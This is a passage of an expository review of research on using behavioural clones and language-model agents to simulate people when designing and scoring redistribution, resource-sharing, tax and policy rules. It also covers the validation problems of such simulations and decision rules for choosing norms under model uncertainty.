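To build the AI-designed rule, Koster and colleagues first recorded games played by about 4,000 people. They trained neural networks to predict each player's next investment from everyone's coins, investments and payouts. These networks served as clones, simulated players that imitate human play without any assumption about what people want. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a planner to find the rule that would win the most votes from the clones. The clones voted according to a formula fitted to human votes, which made a clone more likely to vote for a rule that paid it more relative to its starting coins.

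Training used more than ten million simulated games, far more than people could have played. The resulting rule broadly resembles the liberal egalitarian one, but it returns almost nothing to players who invest less than about half their coins.

New groups of people then played ten rounds under the AI-designed rule and ten under a rival, and voted on which one to use for a final paid game.

| Rival rule | Votes for the AI-designed rule | Votes cast |
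|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% | 776 |
| Libertarian | 60.8% | 740 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% | 1,744 |

Simulations with the clones also correctly predicted the strongest rival to the AI-designed rule. The liberal egalitarian rule won a simulated tournament between many hand-made rules, and when people voted, it came closest to beating the AI-designed rule. When starting coins were most unequal, people had no clear preference between the two, and the AI-designed rule got 47.4% of the votes.

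Koster and colleagues also trained 61 former players for about an hour to redistribute the fund as referees, and paid them for each vote they won. In this test, 62.4% of voters preferred the AI-designed rule to the human referees. The referees had given poorer players too little credit for investing most of what they had.

In this study, the players' votes replace a value measure written by the designer. This removes the risk that a formula for fairness leaves out something people care about. But a majority can vote for a rule that treats a minority badly, as Koster and colleagues acknowledge.

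### Clones compared with reward maximisers

In the same study, Koster and colleagues directly tested whether human data improve the rule. They trained another planner in the same way, but replaced the clones with players who try to maximise their own return. By their description, these players know the redistribution rule exactly. After each round, the players adjust their investment in the direction that would have earned them more, assuming that the others don't change theirs.

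People preferred the rule trained on clones by 421 votes to 315 (57.2%). The whole advantage came from games in which players started with different numbers of coins, where the rule got 350 of 588 votes (about 60%). When players started with equal coins, it got 71 of 148 votes, close to a tie.

The rule trained on reward maximisers paid out mainly to the three poorer players, who hold most of the votes. When people played under it, the richer player quickly stopped investing, so the fund shrank and even the poorer players lost out.

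This is the best evidence that the choice of simulated agents affects how well a rule works for people, because the two planners otherwise had the same training. But the reward maximisers voted using the formula fitted to human votes, so the comparison measures only the benefit of data on how people invest. The reward maximisers also considered only the current round, and agents that plan ahead might have produced a better rule.

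*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from both projects, gives reasons people may differ from rational agents. People may prefer equal shares even when some have contributed more, and may think only a few steps ahead about what others will do. It concludes that designers may need to model human behaviour to find rules that work.

The AI Economist is not a second test of this point. Its tax schedule did reasonably well with people, but nobody trained a planner on clones for the same economy, so we don't know whether human data would have helped.

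Agents that learn from rewards can reproduce some human responses to a change of rules. In an experiment described by McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2025), human groups playing a public-goods game called Clean Up succeeded when players could recognise one another and track reputations, but failed when everyone was anonymous. Artificial agents with a model of reputation showed the same difference. A designer could have used these agents to rank the two conditions correctly, but would have had to know beforehand that reputation was important, because the agents had a mechanism for it built in.

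### Sharing a common pool

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of a rule for sharing resources. Four players depend on a pool that starts at its maximum of 200 units. In each of 40 rounds, a rule allocates units to the players, who keep some and return the rest. Whatever they return grows by 40%, and the game ends if the pool is empty.

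If the rule hands out the whole pool and the players keep a fraction k, the next pool is 1.4 × (1 − k) times the current one. The pool therefore stays full if players keep two sevenths, or about 29%.

| Share that players keep | Change in the pool per round | Total kept over 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | None | 2,286 |
| 35% | −9% | 760 |
| 50% | −30% | 333 |

A model that predicts that people will keep 29% when they actually keep 35% overestimates their total earnings threefold. The game is a demanding test for simulated players because a small error in their behaviour grows over 40 rounds.

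The hand-made rules divide the pool equally, in proportion to what each player last returned, or by a half-and-half mixture of the two. Equal division rewards players who return nothing, but the proportional rule permanently excludes them, because a player who gets nothing can't return anything in the next round.

Koster and colleagues trained clones on 537 human games, then trained a planner to maximise the clones' total earnings. They tested the planner and the three hand-made rules with 160 groups of four people, with 40 groups per rule.

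| Rule | Games lasting all 40 rounds | All four players still active at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% |
| Trained planner | 65% | In more than half of the surviving games |

People earned about 150% more under the planner than under the proportional rule, the best hand-made rule. When a player returned too little, the planner usually excluded them for one to five rounds, then made a generous offer to bring them back. It was stricter when the pool was low.

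The results also show how much depends on the value measure. The Gini index of earnings was about 0.2 under the planner, just under 0.4 under the proportional rule, and about 0.1 under the equal and mixed rules. By Montes and Sierra's formula, 1 − 2 × GI, equal division scores about 0.8 for equality and the planner about 0.6. A designer who looked only at this score would choose equal division, even though 95% of groups ran out of resources under it. It scores well because everyone ended up similarly poor. Using the clones would not have prevented this mistake, because the error is in the measure, not the simulated behaviour.

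### How well the clones predicted people

Koster and colleagues found that the clones played almost exactly like people. The simulated and human results overlapped closely under all four rules in earnings, inequality, the number of active players and the time until the pool ran dry. This is much stronger evidence than a match under a single rule would be.

They then wrote a simpler rule that imitates the planner. It gives equal division a weight of

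w = (R / 200)²²

where R is the size of the pool, and gives the proportional rule the rest. The weight is 1 when the pool is full, 0.32 at 190 units and 0.10 at 180. At 150 it is practically zero. In simulation, this rule did about as well as the planner. When people tried it, their earnings didn't differ significantly from those under the planner, and the outcome was more equal.

The clones had not seen any games under the simpler rule, so this was a real prediction, but the rule was close to their training data. Those data included many mixtures of equal and proportional division. The simpler rule is always one of these mixtures, and only the way the mixture changes with the pool was new. Koster and colleagues explain in the preprint that the training games also included some under an early prototype of the planner. We don't know how well the clones would predict play under a rule unlike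 any in their data, such as one that lets players vote to exclude someone.

A clone can also match human play for the wrong reasons, as equifinality implies. Koster and colleagues used four versions of the clone, which gives some protection, but they didn't choose the versions for accuracy alone. They also selected for high earnings under the hand-made rules and low earnings under random allocation.

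In longer simulations, the clones' games lasted 271 rounds on average under the planner and 105 under the proportional rule, with wide variation under both. The human games stopped after 40 rounds. By then, 26 of 40 groups had survived under the planner and 24 of 40 under the proportional rule, so the data hardly test the clones' forecast that the planner makes the pool last longer.

### A popular rule and a profitable one

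Koster and colleagues later trained new clones on 990 games and used them to design a second planner. In a test with 80 groups per rule, people earned more under this planner than under the simpler rule, but the simpler rule led to more equality. The clones had roughly predicted both differences. Which rule ranks first therefore depends on whether the designer prefers total earnings or equality.

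The players clearly preferred the simpler rule. They rated it fairer and easier to understand, and were keener to play under it again. This may partly reflect the instructions. Players under the simpler rule were told how it worked, while those under the planner were told only that it aimed to help everyone make as much money as possible. A designer looking only at earnings would have missed this preference, and the clones could not reveal it because they imitate how much people return, not how they feel about a rule.

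Experience seems to strengthen the planner's advantage. In another experiment, the same groups played three games in a row, each about 27 rounds long. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the second planner but fell under the proportional rule, even though players under that rule had been told explicitly how much they could keep without shrinking the pool. Players had a fair amount of time to find a weakness in the planner, and they don't appear to have found one. In the Colombian firewood experiment, by contrast, the quota worked well at first but failed once villagers learned how weakly it was enforced.

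### Choosing who interacts with whom

A rule can also change which people interact. McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, studied groups of 16 players linked in a network. In each of 15 rounds, players chose whether to cooperate with their neighbours. Cooperating cost 0.05 per neighbour and gave each neighbour 0.10. A planner then recommended making or breaking links, and the players decided whether to accept.

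McKee and colleagues trained the planner on simulated human players. They then ran the game with 768 people in 48 groups. Thirteen groups (208 people) played under the trained planner, and the rest played under one of three simpler rules. If the value is cooperation, graded as 2c − 1, where c is the share of players who cooperate, the final rounds give these scores:

| Rule for recommending links | Groups | Cooperation in the last round | Score |
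|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 11 | 42.8% | −0.14 |
| Random changes | 13 | 57.0% | 0.14 |
| Separate defectors from cooperators | 11 | 61.2% | 0.22 |
| Trained planner | 13 | 77.7% | 0.55 |

Groups began with an average cooperation rate of 69.5%, so the trained planner was the only rule under which cooperation increased.

Earlier approaches separated people who didn't cooperate (defectors) from those who did, partly as a punishment. The trained planner instead placed defectors in small neighbourhoods made up almost entirely of cooperators. Early in the game it often recommended new links between defectors and cooperators, and later it did more to protect cooperators.

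Defectors never earned less on average than cooperators under this planner, so people had reasons to cooperate other than a higher immediate payoff. Simulated players who maximise their payoff in each round would always defect, whatever the pattern of links, because their own choice doesn't affect what their neighbours give them in that round. A planner trained on them therefore couldn't have learned which links encourage cooperation.

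However, a rule can reach this level of cooperation without coming from a simulation. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, added bots with hand-written instructions to human networks. When the bots intervened in people's choice of partners, cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4%. McKee and colleagues based their rule for separating defectors on this line of work, but the rule reached only 61.2% cooperation in their own experiment. The two games differ, so the percentages can't be compared directly, but the large gap suggests that a rule's score with one group of people in one game may not carry over to another group and game, even when both groups are real people.

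### From a game to an institution

The most recent follow-up, *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026), returns to simulation and involves no human subjects. It extends the common-pool problem to networks in which each participant is also a local pool, and its agents follow an evolutionary rule. It can suggest new allocation rules to test, but it adds no evidence about whether such rules work with people.

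In all the human experiments, the games were short and the stakes were small. A point in the common-pool game was worth 0.8 pence, so a player in a group that kept the pool full would earn about 11 pence a round. With a year's income at risk, people might play differently and look harder for ways round a rule. The players also couldn't hide income, move away or campaign for a different rule.

Koster and colleagues excluded games in which someone dropped out, about 10% of games in the common-pool study. This makes sense for a laboratory game, but in a real institution, people leaving may be one of the main effects of a bad rule. They recruited participants only from the UK and the US and did not collect data on age or gender, so they can't tell whether the planner works better for some groups than for others.

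Each team also tested only a few rules on people, after some selection. Zheng and colleagues mention that planners trained to behave more randomly transferred less well. Koster and colleagues had tried their first common-pool planner on people in exploratory games before the main experiment. Retesting it with new groups was good practice, but the published results still don't show how often a rule with a high simulated score fails when first tried on people, which a designer with only one attempt needs to know.

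Clones have so far given the most accurate predictions, but they require data that few governments have. Koster and colleagues could assign hundreds of groups to different allocation rules and record every decision. A tax authority has records only from the few tax codes its citizens have lived under, and it can rarely assign people to new ones at random. It would have no human behaviour to clone for a rule that differs greatly from those codes.

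## Language models as the simulated population

The clones in the common-pool games predicted people well because they had learned from hundreds of human games under similar rules. A language model might not need such recordings, because it has learned from an enormous amount of text about how people work, vote, share and cheat, and a modeller can describe an untried rule to it. If its choices resembled those of real people, it would give designers the behavioural rule that a tax authority cannot get from its own records.

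### A persona, a situation and a choice

At each step, the modeller sends the language model a prompt containing a persona and a description of that person's situation, and the model replies with a choice. *TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulates 50 households this way. The paper's example is Adam Mills, 58, who delivers newspapers in San Antonio, Texas. His prompt gives his expected pay for the month ($567), his savings ($13,072), prices, the interest rate and the tax rate in each income bracket. The model, qwen-turbo-2024-09-19, returns two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how willing Mills is to work that month and one for the share of his money he will spend. The program turns all the households' answers into production, wages and prices, which go into the next month's prompts.

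Another language model, the planner, sets the tax rates. Wang and colleagues compared its taxes with US federal rates, a Saez schedule and no taxes over 120 months, scoring each by equality times average wealth. The planner's taxes did not score clearly better than the federal rates or the Saez schedule for the first 40 months, but then scored higher than both. The untaxed society scored lowest throughout.

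Wang and colleagues call the result robust because the planner also did well when it ran on two other models, qwen-max and GPT-4o. But they kept the same model for the households, whose behaviour the score depends on, and they did not compare the simulated households with real ones.

The untaxed society had unemployment above 10%, compared with 2% to 5% under the three tax systems, and the lowest average wealth. In the AI Economist, by contrast, taxes lowered productivity. If the households followed a hand-written rule, a reader could look up why they work less without taxes. Here a language model makes the decisions, and the prompt tells it to return only the two numbers, without its reasoning. The example prompt, written for a household member called Mills, also leaves out the equal share of tax revenue that every household gets back, so he decides how much to work without knowing about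 it. He can't hide income either, because the modeller still chooses which actions are possible.

Replacing hand-written rules with a language model can change a simulation's results a great deal. *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2025) simulated farmers who share water in the Amu Darya basin in Central Asia. Farmers played by language models behaved very differently as a group from farmers who followed hand-written rules. Telling the language models to be altruistic or rational had less effect than changing the farmers' payoffs in a game-theoretic version of the simulation, so personas may not give modellers much control over behaviour.

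### Workers who are told what to maximise

In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) simulate 100 workers with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They draw the workers' skills from US census data and give each worker an age, an occupation and opinions about tax. The workers choose their weekly hours, and a planner running on the same model adjusts the tax brackets.

The workers' goal is a utility formula written by the researchers, although their personas look realistic. The prompts also indicate which way to adjust. For example, a worker is told that cutting hours lowered utility and that the hours are therefore too low. In one version, workers also lose utility when they judge a tax unsatisfactory, which gives the personas more influence. In the other version, the workers closely resemble the AI Economist's reward maximisers, except that their instructions are in English.

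Karten and colleagues write in their summary that the planner improves on Saez, but the Saez schedule scored higher in both of their comparisons. With seven tax brackets, the planner's taxes raised social welfare by 93% over US federal rates, and the Saez schedule raised it by 114%. The researchers found that schedule by trying variations on the planner's own solution, so it was not independent of the planner.

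The welfare measure divides each worker's utility by their pre-tax income, to give poorer workers more weight. If a tax leads a worker to earn 80 instead of 100, and their utility falls from 100 to 90, they are worse off, but their contribution to the score rises from 1 to 1.125. Pre-tax incomes stayed fairly stable in the simulation, so this flaw may have had little effect, but a search over many taxes could select one that scores well because of it.

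### The same cap with six different models

In resource-sharing simulations, copies of a language model manage a resource such as a fishery, which collapses if they take too much. The best-known of these simulations is GovSim. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), which introduced it, reported that even the best model prevented collapse in fewer than 54% of runs.

Newer simulations have more mixed results. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents share a pool of $120 that doubles after each round, up to its original size. When all four had equal power, five of the six models in the main comparison kept the pool going for 12 rounds in every run. This doesn't show how far models have improved since 2024, because the game is more forgiving. An agent gives up little by showing restraint, since it earns 33 cents for each dollar it takes and 25 cents for each dollar that anyone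 leaves in the pool.

Borah then let one agent move last, after seeing what the others took. A "boss" could take at most $30 per round, while a "king" could take everything that was left. The boss's limit is close to a norm that caps the powerful agent's share, so the results of the two games can be used to score that norm. In the table, a run scores +1 if the pool lasts 12 rounds and −1 if it doesn't.

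| Model playing all four agents | Runs that last, with the cap | Runs that last, without it | Relative alignment of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0% | +2.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40% | 0% | +0.8 |
| o3 | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The cap has the largest effect the scale allows with GPT-5, is unnecessary with GPT-4o, and isn't enough with GPT-4o-mini. Choosing a language model clearly amounts to choosing a behavioural rule, even though each percentage comes from only five runs and the agents' titles change along with the cap.

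Human data give some guidance on which model to choose. The game comes from a laboratory experiment with 280 people. Borah found that kings played by GPT-4o behaved most like the human ones, while smaller models took three to four times as much. But the people played only one round, so their choices can't show whether a human king would ruin the pool over twelve rounds.

### Agents who write their own laws

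*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) extends GovSim by letting five agents propose laws as short programs, vote on them and live under them. It tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, with five runs each. When fish were plentiful, lawmaking raised the share of communities that survived without anyone starving from 52.5% to 75%. This gain equals a relative alignment of +0.45 when graded like Borah's runs, but it is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.21). When the lake could not feed all five agents, the share rose only from 0% to 2.5%.

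In the scarce fishery, letting the agents reason at greater length raised the score from 2.5% to 27.5%, or 11 runs out of 40. Giving them a treasury with savings in it raised the score by the same amount. With longer reasoning, all 11 successful communities had expelled members, while with the treasury, ten of the 11 kept everyone. The measure counts only starvation, so expelling members doesn't lower a community's score.

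### A larger share of a smaller output

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) describes another case in which a score does not match an outcome. The simulated agents are farms run by gpt-6-luna. Half grow barley and half grow hops, so they must trade to make beer. Each farm then decides how much beer to send to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Farms that invest more take over more of the farms that close, so selection favors farms that send less beer to humans.

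Each farm follows a short list of written principles, which it revises after every round. Chassang compared three starting lists, with ten runs of 100 rounds each. Altruists send at least half their beer to humans. Altruistic enforcers also refuse to trade with farms that don't commit to sharing. Norm enforcers also refuse farms that aren't selective about their own trading partners.

| Starting principles | Share of beer sent to humans | Beer sent to humans | Total beer produced |
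|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 |
| Altruistic enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 |

Chassang calls the share sent to humans the alignment rate. Norm enforcers raised it by about 23% compared with altruistic enforcers (p = 0.059). But they refused so many trades that production fell by 17%, and humans received only 2% more beer, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.86). A designer would therefore have reason to prefer norm enforcers when grading the share sent to humans, but not when grading the amount humans receive.

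A fourth list relaxes the restrictions on trade when sharing becomes rare. It did better on both measures, with a share of 33% and 4,334 units of beer for humans.

The comparison between the two kinds of enforcer also depends on how the program picks which principle to rewrite. In single runs with an older model, gpt-5-mini, norm enforcers sent humans 30% more beer than altruistic enforcers in one version of the program and 11% less in another that differed only in this respect.

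### Agents who barely react to the stakes

A simulation can compare norms only if it gets people's reactions to a change right. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models react at all when the stakes change in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*. In their game, six players start with 40 units each and can pay into a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining money with probability p.

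If the players split the target equally, each pays 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody pays, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, an average of 36 when p is 0.1 and 4 when p is 0.9. The group should therefore pay nothing when the risk p is below one half and meet the target when it is above. In earlier experiments, human groups reached the target mostly when the risk was high.

The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Four of the five paid roughly the equal share at every risk above zero. Four also paid when the risk was zero and the money could achieve nothing. When asked separately, several could correctly say which choice earned more at a given risk, but they kept paying the same amount.

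A modeller who tested these agents only at high risk would see groups meet the target, much as people do. At low risk, the agents' behaviour would no longer match people's. If the models treated the chance of a fine in the same way, changing the detection rate in a simulation would not change the agents' behaviour, even if it would change people's.

Agents can also reproduce a human result while behaving differently from people. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) compares language models with people in a game where players contribute to a common fund and can reward or punish one another. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, and people contributed 18.3. But people punished 1.66 times for every reward, while conventional models like Llama punished at most half as often as they rewarded. A norm that banned punishment would therefore remove about 62% of people's rewards and punishments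 combined, but at most a third of the models', a difference that average contributions don't show.

### Realistic answers and wrong effects

In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) measured both kinds of accuracy on the same simulated people. They used data from an experiment in which 59,508 participants from 62 countries each saw either one of 11 messages about climate change or no message. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku received each participant's profile and message, if any, and predicted the person's beliefs, support for climate policies and performance on a task that could get up to eight trees planted.

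| Average error, in points out of 100 | Individual answers | Effect of a message |
|---|---|---|
| Three language models | 24.3 to 26.1 | 8.7 to 9.4 |
| Two regressions fitted to human answers | 23.0 to 23.7 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The language models predicted individual answers almost as well as the regressions did, but their errors in predicting the messages' effects were twice as large. An error of nine points out of 100 is 0.18 on a scale from −1 to +1, so a simulated lead of 0.1 over having no norm would mean little. Across countries, accuracy on answers was almost unrelated to accuracy on effects (correlation 0.10).

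Improving the match could even make the predicted effects less accurate. Li and Ji looked for better prompts using only people who had seen no message, as a designer with data from the current rules would have to do. The prompt that gave the best match, which added answers from similar people, made the predicted effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the effect on tree planting rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A prompt that made the model reason from a person's values to their actions usually improved the predicted effects, but a designer would not reliably have picked it by the match.

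One cause seems to be that the models exaggerate how closely behaviour follows opinion. Among the participants, belief in climate change had only a 0.11 correlation with tree planting. Among GPT-4o-mini's simulated people, the correlation was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 with the prompt about values. A model that makes this mistake about taxes might predict that an honesty campaign would sharply reduce evasion by convincing people that evasion is wrong.

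These results concern messages, not norms with penalties, and the three models are small and no longer current. Larger models may predict effects better, but a designer would have to check their predictions against measured effects, since a good match on answers is weak evidence that a model predicts effects well.

### Real voters in their own constituencies

*ABSClaw* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows what real population data can add. The system builds a simulation from a plain-language request. For the Scottish Parliament election of May 2026, the researchers created personas from census records and placed 60 in each of the 73 constituencies. GPT-5.5 built the simulation, and Gemini 2.5 Flash made the agents' choices. The researchers then shuffled the same personas among the constituencies and reran the simulated election.

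The average error in party vote shares was 9.1 percentage points when the personas were in their true constituencies and 16.9 when they were shuffled. The true placement did better in 68 of the 73 constituencies. The election took place after both models' training data ended, so the data could not have included the result.

This is good evidence that the model links people's circumstances to their votes realistically. An error of 9.1 points still means about nine voters in 100 would have to switch parties to match the real result, though some of that error is chance because each constituency has only 60 agents. The test also measures how well the simulation reproduces differences between places at one moment, but a designer needs to know how the same people would behave under another rule.

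He and colleagues also simulated traffic during a storm in Finland, a task closer to predicting a response. Local data on roads and weather reduced the average error in traffic flow only from 37 to 33 percentage points.

Another of their simulations uses 2.5 million agents to model who claims public benefits, the behaviour that the Barcelona model left out. It scored 162 out of 200, but the score reflects whether the program runs properly and follows its instructions, and a language model's opinion of the code and the plausibility of the results. A simulation could score well and still produce a rate of claims far from the real one.

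### Wording, variety and memory

Rewording a description can change a language model's behaviour, but not a hand-written rule. In Rehm's simulation, one added sentence could raise the rate at which agents approved their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. The agents also approved the same exile law 8% of the time when the preview named the victim and 55% when the removal would happen later. In the game with the catastrophe, neutral wording made little difference, but telling the models that only their own payoff mattered reduced most of the contributions at zero risk. With that instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and the equal share at high risk.

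Sensitivity to wording can be realistic. The fine for late parents in Asnières may have worked partly because the town justified it by the trouble that lateness caused the staff. But a sentence could affect the simulated population much more than the real one, or in the opposite direction. The score therefore also depends on the prompt, and a designer should at least check whether the ranking of norms stays the same when the wording changes.

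Low variety among simulated people is harder to notice, because the averages can still be right. Li and Ji cite earlier work in which simulated people matched human averages but differed too little from one another. A quota would seem less effective than it is, as in the irrigation example, because the simulation would lack the heavy users the quota restrains.

A simulation can look more accurate than it is if the model's training data included the real outcome. The Haifa study is famous, so a model that predicts more lateness under a fine may only be repeating the published result, and it could still be wrong about an unfamiliar fine. Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing events from after the training data ended, as He and colleagues did with the election. For the storm, they removed place names and other clues from the prompts.

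### Do language models make validation easier or harder?

The main argument for using language models is that they can simulate behaviour that older simulations leave out, such as conversation and people's own interpretations of a rule. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes work with emergency planning officials who were dissatisfied with existing exercises and models, which gave them little help in thinking about what everyone else would be doing at the same time. According to the study, language model simulations are partly random and hard to validate, but can be useful under specific design conditions. An official looking for gaps in an evacuation plan can use a simulation even if it isn't right on average, because they can check each gap it finds, but a designer who adopts the norm with the highest score has no similar way to check the result.

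Critics point out that agent-based models were already difficult to validate. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that language models add complexity, so small design choices may grow into large differences in outcome. It calls for systematic tests of whether results survive changes in those choices. The relative alignment of Borah's cap ranged from 0 to +2.0 depending on the model, which supports the case for such tests. They can expose fragile results, but a stable result could still be wrong, because every version of the simulation may misrepresent people in the same way.

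*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) raises the more basic problem that ordinary accuracy tests compare predictions with what happened, and nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy that was never adopted. This is true of any simulation, but a modeller who writes the rules by hand can inspect each assumption and measure some of them separately. With a language model, many of the assumptions are hidden in the training. On present evidence, language models make validation harder, and their more lifelike agents are not a reason to trust an alignment score more.

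Governments sometimes introduce a rule in one place and not in another, or at random, which lets researchers measure its effect. If the rule was introduced after a model's training data ended, researchers could compare the measured effect with the model's prediction. Such tests still seem to be rare. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) notes that most work on language models as simulated people is not calibrated against observed data. The Scottish election had the right timing for such a test, but the voters were not responding to a new rule.

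## Choosing norms when the model is in doubt

Designers seldom have measurements of how people respond to the kind of rule they are considering, so they usually have to choose norms using models that may be wrong. When several models fit the evidence, a designer can score every norm under each model.

Comparing a norm's results across models sometimes settles whether to adopt it. In Borah's game, the cap on the powerful agent helped with two of the six language models and made no difference with the other four, so a designer who wants the shared pool to last loses nothing by adopting the cap.

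The choice is harder when the highest-scoring norm differs between models, as in the invented example below. A norm's regret under a model is how far it scores below the best available norm under that model.

| Norm | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Worst score | Largest regret | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

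B's lowest score is higher than A's. A has the smaller maximum regret, because choosing A loses at most 0.20 (if model 3 is right), while choosing B could lose 0.55 (if model 1 is right). A also has the higher average. But B scores higher under two of the three models, so a designer who counted wins would choose B.

### What each rule assumes

The worst-case rule needs no probabilities. It suits cases where a norm could cause irreversible harm, but it makes the decision depend entirely on each norm's lowest score across the models. Adding a fourth model in which A scores 0.20 and B scores −0.10 would switch the choice from B to A, however unlikely that model is.

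Minimising the largest regret needs no probabilities either, but the result can depend on norms that the designer rejects. Suppose a third norm, C, scores −0.20, 0.30 and 0.90 under the three models. C's largest regret is 1.15, so the rule rejects it. But C's high score under model 3 raises A's largest regret to 0.80 and B's to only 0.60, so the rule now favours B. This is a drawback in a search like Montes and Sierra's, which generates thousands of candidates partly at random.

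Taking the average assumes that all the models are equally likely, which few designers would defend. It also counts near-copies of a model as separate evidence. If the set contained three almost identical versions of model 3, B would have the higher average, 0.33 against 0.31.

Finding how likely a model must be to change the decision is often easier than estimating how likely it actually is. If models 2 and 3 are equally likely, A has the higher expected score whenever the probability of model 1 is above about 19%. The designer then only has to judge whether model 1 is more likely than that.

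None of these rules protects against an error that all the models share. Suppose all three leave out tax evasion and therefore overrate A by 0.4. A's correct scores would be 0.55, −0.10 and −0.30, and B would be the better choice by average and by regret. A designer using either rule would see only the uncorrected scores and choose A. The worst-case rule happens to select B here, but it would go wrong if the models overrated B by 0.4 instead. Models that are variations on one program are likely to share errors. For example, versions of the tax model with five, ten and sixty evaders would all leave out incomes.

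### Robust decision making

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US policy institute, developed a method called robust decision making for such decisions. Analysts and the people with a stake in the decision first agree on goals and list possible strategies. A computer then runs each strategy through hundreds or thousands of possible futures. The aim is to find a strategy that does well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, even if another would do better in the most likely one.

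*Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025) demonstrates the method with carbon taxes and subsidies for cleaner technology. In its agent-based model, producers choose among energy technologies with high, medium and low emissions. They have imperfect information about cost and performance, and they learn from their own experience and other producers. A technology may become cheaper as more producers adopt it.

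The model has thirty uncertain inputs, such as the future cost of solar power and the damage from climate change. A search program looked for combinations of inputs that were as different from one another as possible but still reproduced economic growth and the market shares of energy technologies from 1950 to 2000, and it found 1,611. Across these combinations, the model's predictions of emissions in the middle of this century differ by up to a factor of ten.

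The analysts compared four strategies: no action, a tax alone, subsidies alone, and both together. They calculated each strategy's regret in every future, using world economic output as one of the measures. Combining the two was the robust choice, whether judged by the range of futures in which its regret was low or by its largest regret.

This agreement makes the result more convincing than a choice between A and B would be, because the designer doesn't have to defend one rule against another. However, all 1,611 futures come from a single program in which producers maximise their economic utility. If real producers respond to a subsidy differently, the error could affect every future.

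The method also uses an algorithm to find the conditions that best separate the futures in which a strategy fails from those in which it succeeds. For norm A, it might find that the score is low whenever more than a tenth of taxpayers evade. The designer could then collect evidence on evasion, or adopt A with a commitment to switch to B if evasion passes that level. This is more useful than a ranking alone because it identifies the assumption that matters and gives the authority something to monitor.

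Decision theorists have found this kind of work puzzling because it often lacks a definite rule for choosing between options. Its practitioners think the people involved have to discuss which rule to use. That seems reasonable, since the rules can rank the same norms differently and none is best in every situation. But those people could then favour the rule that supports the norm they already prefer, so they should agree on the rule before they see the scores.

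### A range of results from one model

A designer with a single model can still vary its inputs and report the range of results, as Manski recommends. That range can be wide, as it is for CovidSim, Imperial College London's simulation of the COVID-19 epidemic. CovidSim represents individuals who meet in households, schools, universities and workplaces, and the UK government relied on it in part when setting policy in March and April 2020.

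CovidSim has 940 input parameters. Many play no part in simulating COVID-19, and the rest are still too numerous to measure accurately. Running the model 3,000 times for each of two scenarios, while varying the 19 most influential inputs together, produces a distribution instead of a single prediction. Both scenarios combine social distancing, school and university closures, isolation of suspected cases and quarantine of their households. They differ in when distancing and closures begin and end.

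| | Stricter scenario | Looser scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Distancing and closures begin above | 60 new intensive care cases a week | 400 |
| They end below | 15 | 300 |
| Average spread of the inputs | 20% | 20% |
| Average spread of predicted deaths | 61% | 39% |
| Amplification of uncertainty | 3.1 times | 2.0 times |

Spread here means the standard deviation divided by the mean. For the stricter scenario, the original prediction was 8,700 deaths over 800 days. The average across the runs was roughly twice that, with a small chance of a total five or six times as high as the original prediction. For the looser scenario, a single run with standard inputs reaches 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but with other plausible inputs the same model reaches that total in under 200 days.

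The uncertainty is also larger, relative to the number of deaths, under the stricter rules. The two scenarios assume slightly different infection rates, so the rules may not account for the whole difference. Still, the difference is a reason to doubt that a model's errors cancel when a designer compares two norms, even when the uncertain inputs are the same.

Three inputs account for about half the variance in deaths in the stricter scenario and two thirds in the looser one: the time between infection and becoming infectious, the effectiveness of social distancing, and the delay before case isolation starts. The last two depend on how people and authorities carry out the rules, which is the hardest thing to know before the rules exist.

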